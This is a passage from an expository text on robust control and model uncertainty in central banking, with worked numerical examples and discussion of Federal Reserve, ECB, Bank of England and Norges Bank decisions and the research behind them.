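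Deák, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *All models are wrong but all can be useful*, object that earlier studies gave each model equal probability regardless of how well it fit the data. They weight three models of the US economy by how well each has forecast, without assuming that any of them is true. One has almost no financial sector, and the other two add different frictions in lending. The first model forecasts well on average, but the other two do significantly better in recessions. A central bank that kept only the model with the best average forecasts would therefore discard the ones it needs most in a crisis.

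They call their robust rule attenuated in the abstract but more aggressive than single-model rules in the introduction, so it is unclear whether it is milder or stronger than the usual ones. They do say clearly that it comes very close to a price-level rule, under which the bank makes up for past misses. After a year of inflation one point too low, for example, the bank aims for correspondingly higher inflation later. All three models are variants of the Smets–Wouters model, and the rule steadies the economy largely because people believe the bank will keep its promise.

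Central banks still compare models more often than they search for a single robust rule. Bobasu, Ciccarelli and Notarpietro, in *Monetary policy transmission*, trace the effects of an unexpected rise in the policy rate in the models of the euro area's central banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Monetary Policy Benchmarks* (2026) instead projects the American economy under several rules in one model, which shows how much the choice of rule matters if that model is right. Testing a rule in only one model can miss problems, however. In *Do We Need Taylor-Type Rules in DSGE?* (2025), a Bank of Russia paper, an ordinary interest rate rule sends the economy on an explosive path if the government ignores its debt.

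## How the public's reaction changes the answer

Engineers developed robust control to steer machines. Unlike a rocket, households and firms change their behavior based on what they expect the policymaker to do next. If a firm expects the central bank to be slow in bringing inflation down, it sets higher prices today, and the bank then has more inflation to remove than it planned for. So a policy that limits losses while people behave as they always have can fail once they understand it and adjust to it.

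### Commitment and discretion

A central bank acts under commitment if it decides in advance how it will respond to each possible event and then follows that plan, even when it would rather do something else. It acts under discretion if it makes a fresh decision each time, taking people's existing expectations as given.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 why a bank with discretion can end up worse off. Suppose, as Friedman and Phelps argued, that only surprise inflation raises output above its normal level:

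output gap = inflation − expected inflation

Suppose also that the bank would like an output gap of 1. With inflation measured from its target, the loss is

inflation² + (output gap − 1)²

If people expect inflation to be on target, the bank does best by choosing inflation of 0.5. People then learn to expect 0.5, so the bank chooses 0.75, and so on until expected and actual inflation are both 1. The output gap is then zero and the loss is 2. A bank that could commit to hitting its target would also have an output gap of zero, but its loss would be 1. Economists call the extra point of inflation an inflation bias.

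Giordani and Söderlind report Hansen and Sargent's result that doubt about the model makes this bias worse. A bank that fears model errors worries that output will be lower than its model predicts, so it acts as if it wanted even more output. If the bank in the example plays the penalty game with θ = 2, and the imaginary opponent distorts output, the output term counts double. Inflation then settles at 2 and the loss is 5. Giordani and Söderlind find that fear of model errors also raises inflation in a model with many periods.

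A bank can avoid this trap by not trying to push output above its normal level. But discretion still causes trouble for such a bank, and doubt can then help or hurt.

### When people expect caution

Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, put Brainard's advice in medical terms: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose." The comparison leaves out the public's expectations about future policy, because a medicine's effect seldom depends on what the patient expects the doctor to prescribe next.

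Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, take Brainard's problem and add expected inflation:

inflation = expected inflation + shock − (effect of policy × response)

Their bank cares only about inflation. As before, the effect of policy has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, so a cautious bank offsets 80 per cent of the inflation it faces. The shock to inflation is one point.

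If the shock takes people by surprise, they expect inflation to be on target. The bank responds by 0.8, as Brainard would advise, and leaves inflation 0.2 points too high. If people see the shock coming, they know the bank will leave a fifth of it, so they expect inflation to be 0.2 points above target. The bank then faces 1.2 points of excess inflation, responds by 0.96 and leaves 0.24. People anticipate this too, and expected inflation keeps rising until it reaches 0.25 points above target. At that point the bank faces 1.25 points, responds by 1 and leaves 0.25.

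| Shock and bank | Response | Average inflation above target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, cautious bank | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Surprise, bank that ignores its doubts | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Foreseen, cautious bank | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Foreseen, bank that ignores its doubts | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

After a foreseen shock, the cautious bank moves its rate as far as a bank with no doubts, but still misses its target. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. A bank that could commit would respond by 0.8 to surprises and in full to foreseen shocks. Its interest rates would be the same as the cautious bank's, but inflation would on average be on target after a foreseen shock, because nobody would expect the bank to hold back.

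If the bank can't commit, society can appoint someone less cautious than itself to run it, an idea that Dupraz and colleagues adapt from a 1985 proposal by Kenneth Rogoff. If half of all shocks are foreseen, the best appointee in the example gives uncertainty only about 40 per cent of the weight that society gives it, and so responds to surprises by about 0.90 instead of 0.80. That response is too aggressive for surprises, but it reduces the harm from foreseen shocks.

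How soon the problem appears depends on how people form their expectations. If news spreads slowly, the bank can move gently at first but must eventually go as far as a bank without doubts. If firms look ahead when they set prices, the bank must make the larger move at once. A shock that lowers inflation may also push the bank to the effective lower bound when a bolder bank would have avoided it. People come to expect inflation to stay too low, so the bank must cut its policy rate further to lower the real rate by the same amount.

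The argument applies best to shocks that everyone can see, such as a rise in oil prices, and to a bank whose habits people know well. It also assumes that the public knows how strong policy's effects are, even though the bank does not. The same three economists concede in *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a Banque de France summary for general readers, that their model is too simple to show how much harm caution does in practice. They add that central bankers have other reasons to move gradually, including the risk of financial instability.

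### When people expect toughness

Doubt can also make a bank tougher on inflation, and the public's reaction then helps the bank. In *How Robustness Can Lower the Cost of Discretion*, Dennis (2010) studies a bank that plays Hansen and Sargent's penalty game under discretion, in an economy where households and firms trust the reference model. He finds that the bank's doubts usually improve the outcome even if the reference model is correct.

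A two-year example shows why. A shock adds one point to inflation this year and another next year, after which it disappears. Inflation each year is

expected inflation for the following year + output gap + 1

The loss is the sum of squared inflation and squared output gaps over the two years. With θ = 2, a robust bank whose opponent distorts inflation acts as if squared inflation counted double.

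| Bank | Inflation, year 1 | Output gap, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Output gap, year 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion, no doubts | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.63 |
| Discretion, robust | 0.44 | −0.89 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1.54 |
| Commitment, no doubts | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 1.40 |

Under discretion, a bank that doesn't doubt its model lets inflation rise by half a point in the second year. People foresee this, which makes inflation worse in the first year. With commitment, the bank would promise to be tougher in the second year than it will then want to be. The robust bank is tougher without such a promise because it fears that shocks will do more damage than its model predicts. People know this, so they expect less inflation, and the bank closes about a third of the gap between discretion and commitment.

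If the shock lasts only one year, people have no later toughness to anticipate. The robust bank then gives up more output than it should, and its loss rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

Dennis's results follow the same pattern. In his model, half of each shock remains after one quarter, compared with about 55 per cent in the worst case the bank fears. This and a few other small differences lead the robust bank to raise its rate by 6.9 points after a standard inflation shock, while a bank without doubts raises it by 5.2 points. Both responses are large because the bank cares little about keeping its rate steady. Robustness lowered the loss for almost all the parameter values Dennis tried, though it generally reduced it by much less than commitment would have.

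It failed when he used parameters from a model by Michael Woodford, in which shocks to inflation last one period and inflation doesn't depend on its own past. With those parameters, the bank's fears raised its loss, but by no more than about a quarter of one per cent.

Dennis suggests that a country may benefit from a central bank head who is "suitably pessimistic about the inflationary consequences of shocks". Dupraz and colleagues recommend someone who worries less about uncertainty than society does. These recommendations are compatible because they concern different kinds of doubt. Under discretion, a bank already tends to control inflation too loosely. Pessimism about shocks makes it tighten its control, which can help, whereas the doubt that concerns Dupraz and colleagues, about the effects of policy, makes it hold back and adds to the problem.

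Dennis's recommendation has two weaknesses. The pessimism has to be sincere, because a bank that was only pretending would want to relax once people had set their prices, and people would expect it to. The public must also know about the bank's fears without sharing them. Giordani and Söderlind calculated what happens when only the public is fearful and the bank follows Taylor's rule. People overreact to news because they act as if shocks were more persistent than they are, which raises the variance of inflation by 46 per cent and that of output by 3 per cent.

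### Doubt about what people believe

Woodford asked what a central bank should do if it trusts its model of the economy but can't be sure what people will expect. In his model, the bank considers all public beliefs within a certain relative entropy of the bank's own beliefs and guards against the most harmful ones. People notice what always or never happens, but they can misjudge the odds of anything else.

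This gives the bank a new reason to keep inflation steady. If inflation is normally distributed and people are wrong only about its mean, the relative entropy of their beliefs is the square of their error divided by twice the variance. Suppose they expect inflation to be one point higher than the bank does. If inflation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the relative entropy is only 0.125, so the bank has to take that belief seriously. If the standard deviation is half a point, the relative entropy is 2, and the bank can largely dismiss it.

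Under commitment, the robust bank therefore lets inflation rise less after a cost shock and promises a longer, deeper period of low inflation afterwards. If people's expectations were exactly right, the best policy would eventually return prices to the level they would have reached without the shock. Woodford's bank brings them below that level because it can't count on people to believe its promise in full. Its average inflation target does not change.

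Under discretion, the bank's distrust of people's expectations makes matters worse. After a cost shock, the bank is harmed most if people expect more inflation, because it must then give up more output to keep inflation down. A bank that guards against such beliefs lets inflation rise further than one that trusts people's expectations. If shocks are large enough or the distrust is deep enough, the model has no equilibrium. Promises matter more in this model when people may not fully believe them.

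### What the bank should publish

A robust bank has a forecast from its reference model and another from its worst-case model, and it has to decide what to tell the public. Giordani and Söderlind argue for publishing the reference forecast. In their example, people know that the bank has an accurate model but not what it predicts. Once the bank publishes its forecast, they stop fearing the worst, and the extra variance in inflation and output disappears.

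Giordani and Söderlind admit that their assumptions are unrealistic. The most doubtful is that the bank's model is right. If the model is wrong and people adopt the bank's forecast, they will repeat its mistake in their own prices and wages. The bank will also find it harder to notice the mistake, because surveys of expected inflation will mostly reflect its own forecast.

A robust bank's reference forecast doesn't fully explain its decisions. After an inflation shock, the bank in Dennis's model raises its rate about a third more than it would if it believed that forecast. An outsider who compared the forecast with the rate might think the bank had lowered its inflation target or was hiding bad news.

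Publishing the worst case would explain the bank's choice of rate, but people might mistake the worst case for a prediction. In the two-year example, second-year inflation in the robust bank's worst case is 0.67 points above target, twice what the reference model predicts. If people believed it, first-year inflation would rise from 0.44 to 0.56, and the loss would rise from 1.54 to 2.10. A bank with no doubts about its model would have a loss of only 1.63, so the robust bank would have done better without robust control.

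The bank can avoid this problem by publishing a set of scenarios and saying what it would do in each. The robust bank in the example could announce that it will create an output gap of −0.67 next year if the shock continues, and none if it ends. People would then know how the bank intends to respond without having to share its fears, because they could judge for themselves how likely each outcome is.

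### Promises about interest rates

Forward guidance is what a central bank says about the future path of its policy rate. It became prominent after the global financial crisis, when many policy rates were close to the effective lower bound. Longer-term interest rates depend on the short-term rates people expect. If the policy rate is zero and people expect it to be 2 per cent next year, a two-year loan costs about 1 per cent a year. If the central bank promises to keep its rate at zero for both years, and people believe it, the cost falls to about zero even though today's policy rate has not changed.

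The promise works only if people expect the bank to keep it even when it would rather raise rates. This commitment is dangerous because the bank makes the promise using a model in which inflation stays low. If inflation then jumps, the bank must either keep its rate too low or break its word and give people less reason to believe its next promise. Business Today's *economist stresses forward monetary guidance could trap central banks* (2023) reports that Athanasios Orphanides told policymakers at a Bank of Japan event that forward guidance "can become a trap" for this reason.

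*Current Issues in Forward Guidance* (Adrian, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, gives a similar account of the years after the pandemic. Central banks had designed their promises for an economy with too little demand, but then faced large supply shocks and rapidly rising prices. Guidance that had been useful now risked delaying their response. Many banks chose to drop explicit promises and said they would decide as data arrived.

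This experience doesn't weaken Woodford's case for commitment, or that of Dupraz and colleagues. The banks in their models commit to a way of responding to shocks, so their interest rates change when shocks arrive. A bank that promises a zero rate for two years commits to a number that suits one forecast. Adrian similarly distinguishes explicit commitments about future policy from communication about forecasts and the bank's reaction function, the way it adjusts policy as conditions change.

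A promise can also include an exit condition, such as inflation rising above 2.5 per cent. This protects the bank from a mistaken inflation forecast, but the bank will still act too late if policy takes two years to work and inflation is already rising fast when it crosses the threshold.

### The turn to scenarios

In 2024 Ben Bernanke reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England, which had badly underestimated the inflation that followed the pandemic. The Bank had long published a central forecast within a fan chart, whose shaded bands showed the probability of different outcomes. Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast and publish alternative scenarios. He left open whether it should also publish a forecast of its own policy rate.

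Scenarios have a clear advantage over fan charts for a bank that doubts its model. A fan chart shows how far inflation might differ from the forecast but not why, and the right policy depends on the reason. An energy shock that will soon fade calls for a much milder response than a rise in expected inflation, but the fan chart looks the same in both cases.

By 2026 the ECB was using scenarios regularly. *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane 2026) shows a baseline for oil and gas prices alongside milder, adverse and severe scenarios, for both the June and September projections. ECB staff based these scenarios on percentiles, so they describe risk more than ambiguity. A range of energy prices also covers only part of what a committee may be unsure about. Two members could agree on the price of oil and still disagree, like Kohn's two policymakers, about how long the resulting inflation would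 last.

The Bank of Canada has also promoted scenarios while remaining reluctant to say more about interest rates. In November 2026, Deputy Governor Gravelle explained in the speech *Setting the scenario* (2026) how scenarios help the Bank consider different paths for the economy and inflation. The same day, BNN Bloomberg reported that a senior Bank official was resisting the idea that it needed to set out its possible rate path more clearly (*Bank of Canada official downplays need for more forward guidance on rate*, 2026).

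Adrian wants banks to go further and use scenarios to show how policy would adjust to different combinations of inflation, weak demand and financial stress. The models in this section support him, because the cautiousness bias arises from people expecting the bank to hold back, and a scenario that shows inflation but not the bank's response does nothing to correct that belief. But people may treat a published rate as a promise. The economy will never follow any scenario exactly, and they may hold the bank to whichever one seems closest.

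There is little direct evidence on whether scenarios inform people or confuse them. In a laboratory experiment that Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen published in 2021, participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy where their forecasts affected the outcome. Single-number projections guided expectations better than projections that also showed the uncertainty around the number, and reduced disagreement among participants. This suggests that a bank may lose some influence over expectations if it publishes several possible futures. But the experiment tested ranges, which, unlike scenarios, don't explain why the forecast might be wrong. Stronger influence is also useful only if the bank's number is roughly right. A more direct test would be to ask firms, before and after a bank publishes its scenarios, what they think it would do if inflation rose by a percentage point.

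## The Federal Reserve: late disinflation, deflation insurance and pessimistic forecasts

Economists have used robust control to explain the Federal Reserve's past decisions as well as to advise it on future ones. The interest rate alone does not show whether a central bank doubted its model, so explaining a decision also requires knowing how the members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the policy rate, reasoned. For the 1970s, the evidence comes mainly from a simulation. For 2003 there are officials' own explanations, and for the years since 1987 there are transcripts.

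### The delayed disinflation of the 1970s

American inflation rose during the 1960s, was high and volatile in the 1970s, and fell sharply only in the early 1980s. By the early 1970s, the data already supported Friedman and Phelps's view that higher inflation cannot hold unemployment down for long. In *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2004) asked why the Federal Reserve took another decade to act on this evidence.

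They simulated a central bank that considers three versions of the Phillips curve. In the first, named after Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, the bank can lower unemployment permanently by accepting higher inflation. In the second, which follows Solow and James Tobin, the gain is temporary. In the third, which follows Robert Lucas and Sargent, only surprise inflation affects unemployment, so the best plan is always zero inflation. Each quarter from 1960 to 2002, the simulated bank receives the actual inflation and unemployment figures, re-estimates the models and updates their probabilities. It then plans the inflation rate with the lowest expected loss, giving equal weight to inflation and unemployment.

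The bank starts by giving the Samuelson–Solow model a probability of 98 per cent, and the data of the 1960s give it no reason to revise that. Then inflation and unemployment rise together, which the model cannot easily explain, and by the mid-1970s the model's probability is almost zero. The probability of the Lucas–Sargent model reaches about 50 per cent in 1973 and nearly 100 per cent in 1975. But the bank still does not plan for zero inflation. At the end of 1975 it intends to bring inflation down from 7.75 to only 6.25 per cent over two years, and at the end of 1979 from 9.75 to 6.25 per cent.

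The bank holds back because the two models it has almost rejected predict unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression if it goes straight to zero inflation. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of them predicts something worse, an economy that moves further from normal every quarter. In the mid-1970s the predicted deviations grew by a factor of up to 1.2 a quarter, so their squares, which the bank counts as losses, grew by a factor of up to 1.44. The bank discounts future losses by only about 1 per cent a quarter, so the total is infinite. Multiplying an infinite loss by a tiny probability still gives an infinite loss, so the bank has to avoid zero inflation as long as it gives that model any chance at all.

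Cogley and Sargent's bank averages over its models rather than using minimax, and it ends up close to the minimax choice only because one of the losses is infinite. Its plan follows whichever model is unstable at the time, first Solow–Tobin and later Samuelson–Solow. When Cogley and Sargent raised the starting probability of the Solow–Tobin model from 1 to 60 per cent, the plan for the 1970s hardly changed.

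If the feared loss were finite, the probabilities would matter again. Suppose that zero inflation saves the bank a loss of 1 if the Lucas–Sargent model is right, and that a rival model, in which zero inflation does harm, has a probability of 2 per cent. The bank should then disinflate unless the harm in the rival model is more than 49. A Depression might well do that much harm, but the harm would be finite, because any government would abandon the policy long before unemployment reached 50 per cent. The simulated bank instead evaluates each rule as if it would follow it forever, although it will revise the rule next quarter. Cogley and Sargent tried to allow for this by raising the discount rate from 4 to as much as 20 per cent a year, which made little difference outside 1975 and 1976. To remove the infinite losses, they would have needed a rate of about 45 per cent a quarter.

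The prediction of disaster also depended on whether economists used unemployment to explain inflation or inflation to explain unemployment. In the early 1970s, the two had almost no correlation from one quarter to the next, so either method would give a slope near zero. An economist using the first method would conclude that the bank needed enormous unemployment to bring inflation down, while one using the second would conclude that lower inflation hardly affects unemployment. On data up to the end of 1979, the first method implied that lowering inflation by one point for two years would mean losing 64 per cent of a year's output in the Samuelson–Solow model and 23 per cent in the Solow–Tobin model. With the second method, both figures were below 1 per cent.

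In the late 1970s, leading policy economists thought the models that predicted a disastrous disinflation were probably right. Cogley and Sargent quote a 1978 collection, edited by Arthur Okun and George Perry, in which these economists discussed how to end the inflation. By one of Perry's equations, an extra point of unemployment would lower inflation by 0.3 points after a year and by 0.7 points after three, and would destroy more than a million jobs. Okun put the cost of each point of disinflation at $200 billion, about 10 per cent of a year's output. A bank that simply believed Perry's equation would have delayed disinflation, so if the Federal Reserve agreed with these economists, it needed no special concern for robustness to do the same. The book is therefore evidence of the fear, but not of the reasoning that Cogley and Sargent attribute to their bank, which gives little weight to the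 models it fears.

The protection, if it was that, came with inflation averaging 7.4 per cent a year from 1974 to 1979. In the simulation, the bank changes course when new data make the two older models' predictions less alarming. By the end of 1992, they predict that zero inflation would raise unemployment by only a few points. But the simulated bank could not safely choose zero inflation until 1985, after the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker had already brought inflation down, so the simulation explains the delay better than it explains why the delay ended. The simulated policy also allows more inflation than the Federal Reserve did for much of the 1970s, with a spike in 1975. Cogley and Sargent defend the spike by pointing out that British inflation reached 32 per cent at around that time.

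Cogley and Sargent see some truth in all the other explanations for the late disinflation. Some economists blame the Fed's misjudgement of how much activity the economy could sustain, which Orphanides documented. Others point to the inflation bias of a central bank that cannot commit to future policy, or question the motives of Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman for most of the 1970s. Doubt also does not always delay disinflation. In Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's simulation of a similar economy, a bank that doubted the right coefficients kept average inflation near zero.

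### Insurance against deflation in 2003

In June 2003 the FOMC cut its policy rate to 1 per cent, the lowest in more than four decades, and kept it there for a year. The economy was growing, but inflation was low and falling. The members feared deflation because of the effective lower bound on interest rates. If prices fall by 2 per cent a year, even a policy rate of zero leaves a real rate of 2 per cent, and the bank cannot reduce it by cutting further. Kohn explains, in a passage reproduced in Wrightson's *Kohn, Donald*, that the committee worried about persistently weak activity "with interest rates stuck at zero".

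The committee did not think deflation likely. In May 2003 it said publicly that the probability of a substantial fall in inflation was minor, though greater than that of a rise. Kohn calls the feared outcome "bad but improbable", and says that without the fear of deflation the committee might not have cut the interest rate so far or kept it low for so long. This is much better evidence than any for the 1970s, because a senior official who took part in the decision names the worst case and connects it to the interest rate.

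Alan Greenspan, the chairman, called the general approach risk management. In his 2004 definition, policy should reflect a judgement about "the probabilities, costs, and benefits of the various possible outcomes" (quoted in *Policymakers' Uncertainty*, Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues, 2023). This describes expected loss. A bank that used minimax might not have insured against deflation at all.

Suppose a rate cut lowers the probability of a deflationary trap from 5 to 2 per cent. The trap would cause a loss of 40, and the cut causes a loss of 1 whatever happens, through slightly higher inflation. The cut reduces the expected loss from the trap by 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so it is worth making. But the trap remains possible, so the cut raises the largest possible loss from 40 to 41, and a bank that considered only the worst outcome would not cut. Kohn's comparison with robust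 control is fair as far as it concerns the committee's attention to an extreme event, but he and Greenspan describe reasoning that also depends on how likely the event is.

The cost of this insurance is disputed. In 2007 John Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had kept its rate far below the level his rule prescribed from 2002 onwards, and that this had fed the boom in house building and house prices. In his simulation, a rate closer to the rule would have made both the boom and the bust that followed much smaller. On his account, the committee's insurance against deflation made a housing crash more likely. In the example, if the cut also raised the probability of a housing crash by two percentage points, and a crash cost 20, the cost of the cut would rise to 1.4 and the bank should not make it.

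Bernanke, by then chairman, replied in 2010 that Taylor should have used the inflation forecasts available at the time instead of current inflation. With those forecasts, the rule gave rates much closer to those the committee had set. He added that countries with looser monetary policy had not generally had larger housing booms, and he blamed lax mortgage lending. Greenspan argued that house prices depend on long-term interest rates, which had stopped following the policy rate and were low around the world because of high global saving. Taylor replied to Bernanke that the inflation forecasts had been too low.

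Bernanke's first reply does not fit easily with Kohn's account. If the rule prescribed roughly the rate that the committee chose, the committee took out little insurance and the premium was small. If the rate was as unusual as Kohn suggests, the premium was larger and the housing argument matters more. The international comparison is a stronger answer to Taylor, but it does not rule out that low rates did more harm where lending standards had collapsed. Low rates probably contributed to the boom without being its main cause. The committee's published reasons in 2003 dealt with inflation and growth, so the dispute is largely about a danger that the committee did not weigh against deflation.

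The Fed ended the policy when deflation became less likely and inflation more likely. At the May 2004 meeting, according to the transcripts that Cieslak and colleagues use, Bernanke, then a governor, weighed the risk of impeding the recovery in jobs against the risk of "having to scramble" if inflation rose unexpectedly. The committee began raising its rate the next month in quarter-point steps, so it gave up the insurance slowly. Taylor's complaint covers those years as well.

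### Forecasts that may be worst cases

Before each meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff give the committee a forecast, which for many years appeared in the Greenbook. The members also make their own forecasts, which the Federal Reserve publishes. In 2008 Christina Romer and David Romer compared the two and found that the members' forecasts added almost nothing to the staff's. The best prediction of inflation or unemployment gave full weight to the staff's forecast and none to the members', whose errors were larger on average. Yet the differences seemed to affect policy, which tended to be unexpectedly tight when the members forecast more inflation than the staff. Romer and Romer suggested that the committee should accept the staff's forecasts and only choose among policies.

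Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, reply that the two forecasts serve different purposes. In their account, the staff use the reference model to predict what will happen. The committee doubts that model, so it works out a worst case, as in Hansen and Sargent's penalty game, and publishes it as its forecast. The worst case should be a poor forecast if the staff's model is right, and it should also influence policy, because a robust committee sets its rate in response to it.

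To show that this could produce Romer and Romer's results, Ellison and Sargent simulated an economy in which the committee cannot observe the sustainable rate of unemployment. They then ran Romer and Romer's comparison on 68 periods of simulated data.

| Simulated result | Staff forecast | Committee forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best prediction of inflation | 1.22 | −0.16 |
| Weight in the best prediction of unemployment | 1.02 | −0.15 |
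| Average squared error for inflation | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| Average squared error for unemployment | 2.80 | 3.34 |

The simulated policy was also tighter when the committee's inflation forecast exceeded the staff's, so the defence is possible. But any committee that added noise to the staff's forecast and acted on the result would produce the same pattern, and Romer and Romer accused the real committee of doing something close to that.

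The average differences between the forecasts are a sharper test. The members' inflation forecasts were 0.13 points above the staff's, which fits a worst-case forecast, but their unemployment forecasts were 0.06 points below the staff's, which looks optimistic. Ellison and Sargent answer that the worst case can start with high inflation and low unemployment, since that combination signals large swings in both later. In their simulation this happens only for some degrees of doubt. To match both averages, they have to assume that the committee trusts the model's account of how the economy changes (θ = 76,383) but seriously doubts its estimate of the economy's current state (θ = 238).

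A good fit proves little when two numbers can be adjusted to match two averages. Ellison and Sargent also made sustainable unemployment less persistent than in the estimates they started from, because otherwise the model could hardly produce a noticeable gap between the forecasts. Their simulated committee aims for an unemployment rate a fifth of the sustainable rate, or 1.2 per cent when the sustainable rate is 6. A real committee is unlikely to have had such a target. Some outside support comes from James Bullard, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who commented that most of the committee's discussion concerns the current state of the economy. That fits the kind of doubt Ellison and Sargent need, but forecasters with no interest in worst cases would spend their time the same way.

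The members' remarks do little to support the defence. At the July 1979 meeting one member called the staff forecast reasonable but said he was "a little more pessimistic", which sounds like a prediction. In February 1991 another thought the staff's forecast too rosy and said he would "rather err on the side of too much stimulus". He gave a prediction and, separately, a reason for taking out insurance. Ellison and Sargent read both remarks as support, but concede that it is debatable whether officials see their forecasts as worst cases. The published version, *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012), presents the worst-case reading as an assumption.

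The assumption that the members forecast a worst case is probably false for more recent forecasts. Cieslak and colleagues quote Bernanke as saying that the projections members have submitted since 2007 are explicitly of the most likely outcomes. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, find that the members improved on the staff's forecasts in later years, especially when conditions were unfavourable or uncertain. In Ellison and Sargent's model, the committee's forecast contains no information that the staff's lacks, and greater doubt should make it a worse predictor. A worst-case forecast can be more accurate if the staff's model fails in just the way the committee feared, but that would be a strange thing to rely on. Binder and Wetzel's result also weakens the case for Romer and Romer's proposal to leave forecasting to the staff.

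The simplest reading is that the members publish what they expect, with good or poor judgement, and deal with their fears when they set the interest rate. Vincent Reinhart, a former head of monetary affairs on the Federal Reserve's staff, defended them along these lines, saying that they could be bad forecasters and good policymakers if their differing views informed the decision. That defence doesn't require anyone to have computed a worst case.

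### Uncertainty in the transcripts

The FOMC releases nearly verbatim transcripts of its meetings after five years. Cieslak and colleagues used the transcripts of 227 meetings between August 1987 and December 2015 to find out whether uncertainty makes the committee gentler or tougher. In the first main part of each meeting, staff and members discuss the economy, and in the second the members debate policy. Cieslak and colleagues counted words expressing uncertainty or risk in the first part, sorted them by subject, and compared them with the balance of language favouring tighter or looser policy in the second. Because the discussion of the economy comes first, the uncertainty expressed there is unlikely to result from the policy debate.

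The effect of uncertainty depended on its subject. When uncertainty about inflation was one standard deviation higher, policy language was 0.18 standard deviations tougher, after allowing for the staff's forecasts and the optimism or pessimism of the discussion. The policy rate was 0.31 percentage points higher eight meetings, or about a year, later. Uncertainty about output and jobs was associated with easier policy, but most of this association disappeared once Cieslak and colleagues allowed for the staff's forecasts and for measures of public uncertainty. Such uncertainty seems to matter mainly because it weakens the outlook.

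This differs from attenuation, under which a bank that follows Brainard should sound tougher than usual when inclined to cut rates, because it cuts less, and gentler when inclined to raise them. If doubt makes the bank respond more strongly instead, as in Söderström's model, both predictions reverse. The table compares these predictions with the estimated effect of inflation uncertainty, in standard deviations.

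| Recent direction of policy | If doubt means smaller moves | If doubt means larger moves | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Tougher | Gentler | 0.10 |
| Raising | Gentler | Tougher | −0.06 |
| Neither | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.39 |

Only the last estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first two have the signs that Brainard's argument implies, so there may be some attenuation, but it is too weak to detect in samples of 98 and 67 meetings. Uncertainty about inflation mainly affects the committee when it has no established direction, and it then pushes the committee towards higher rates.

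Cieslak and colleagues explain this by a fear of losing credibility. In their model, inflation usually stays near its expected path but occasionally jumps, and tighter policy makes a jump less likely. If a jump of 4 points has a probability of 5 per cent, for example, the risk adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.76 to the variance of inflation. A rate increase that lowers the probability to 3 per cent reduces this to 0.47. It also lowers average inflation slightly, which is a further benefit if inflation is above target. In line with this, the estimated effect of uncertainty was 0.25 when the staff forecast inflation above its trend and 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, when they did not.

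The transcripts show other officials judging, as Greenspan did, how likely different errors were and how much harm they would do. In September 1996 Janet Yellen, then a governor, said that the economy was in an "inflationary danger zone" and that failing to make even a modest response could undermine the markets' confidence. In March 2005 Roger Ferguson, the vice chair, compared two mistakes. If the committee warned of inflation and was wrong, it and the markets would adjust, but if it failed to warn and inflation rose, it could lose credibility.

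The members expressed much less uncertainty about their models, in words that made up 0.07 per cent of the discussion of the economy, compared with 0.30 per cent for inflation and 0.39 per cent for output and jobs. This difference does not rule out every interpretation based on robust control, because a committee could doubt its model and speak only of inflation risks. But it counts against the idea that the members were systematically correcting the staff's model. Cieslak and colleagues quote Blinder's remark that central bankers "neither know nor care much" about the literature on choosing between models.

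The toughness came from the committee's members. Once Cieslak and colleagues accounted for the members' uncertainty about inflation, the staff's uncertainty had no effect on policy. Uncertainty about inflation did not predict higher inflation later, and the loss of credibility that the members feared did not happen in those 28 years. Their vigilance may have prevented it, or they may have kept rates higher than they needed to. It is impossible to tell which from the transcripts, because the committee never tried the gentler policy in the same conditions.

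## Norway and Sweden: robustness as a reason for higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve insured against deflation in 2003 by keeping its interest rate low. Ten years later, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, kept its rate higher than its inflation forecast alone would have justified, because it feared that cheap credit would push up household debt and house prices until a collapse damaged the whole economy. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its rate in 2010 and 2011, and one of its deputy governors, Lars Svensson, later tried to calculate whether higher rates are worthwhile as insurance against such a collapse.

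### A published criterion

Norges Bank has published forecasts of its own policy rate since 2005, along with criteria for judging them. The first two are that inflation should return to target, which was then 2.5 per cent, and that the bank should balance this against steady output. In March 2012 it replaced two further criteria with a new one, "Monetary policy is robust". Norges Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2012), published that June, gives the new criterion in two parts. The bank should set its rate so that policy "mitigates the risk of a buildup of financial imbalances", such as debts and house prices that have risen too far to last. It should also make "acceptable developments in inflation and output" likely even if the economy works differently from how the bank assumes. Only the second part is robustness in the economists' usual sense, since the first guards against one particular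 danger.

The bank also put the criteria into a loss function for its main model, NEMO, in which households and firms look ahead:

loss = (inflation − target)² + 0.75 × (output gap)² + 0.25 × (change in policy rate)² + 0.05 × (policy rate − normal rate)²

The first two terms are the usual ones for inflation and output, but the bank thought the output term also added robustness, because financial imbalances often build up in booms. The third term penalises sudden changes in the interest rate, so that the bank can see the effects of each change before making the next. The fourth penalises rates far from the normal level, which the bank then put at around 4 per cent.

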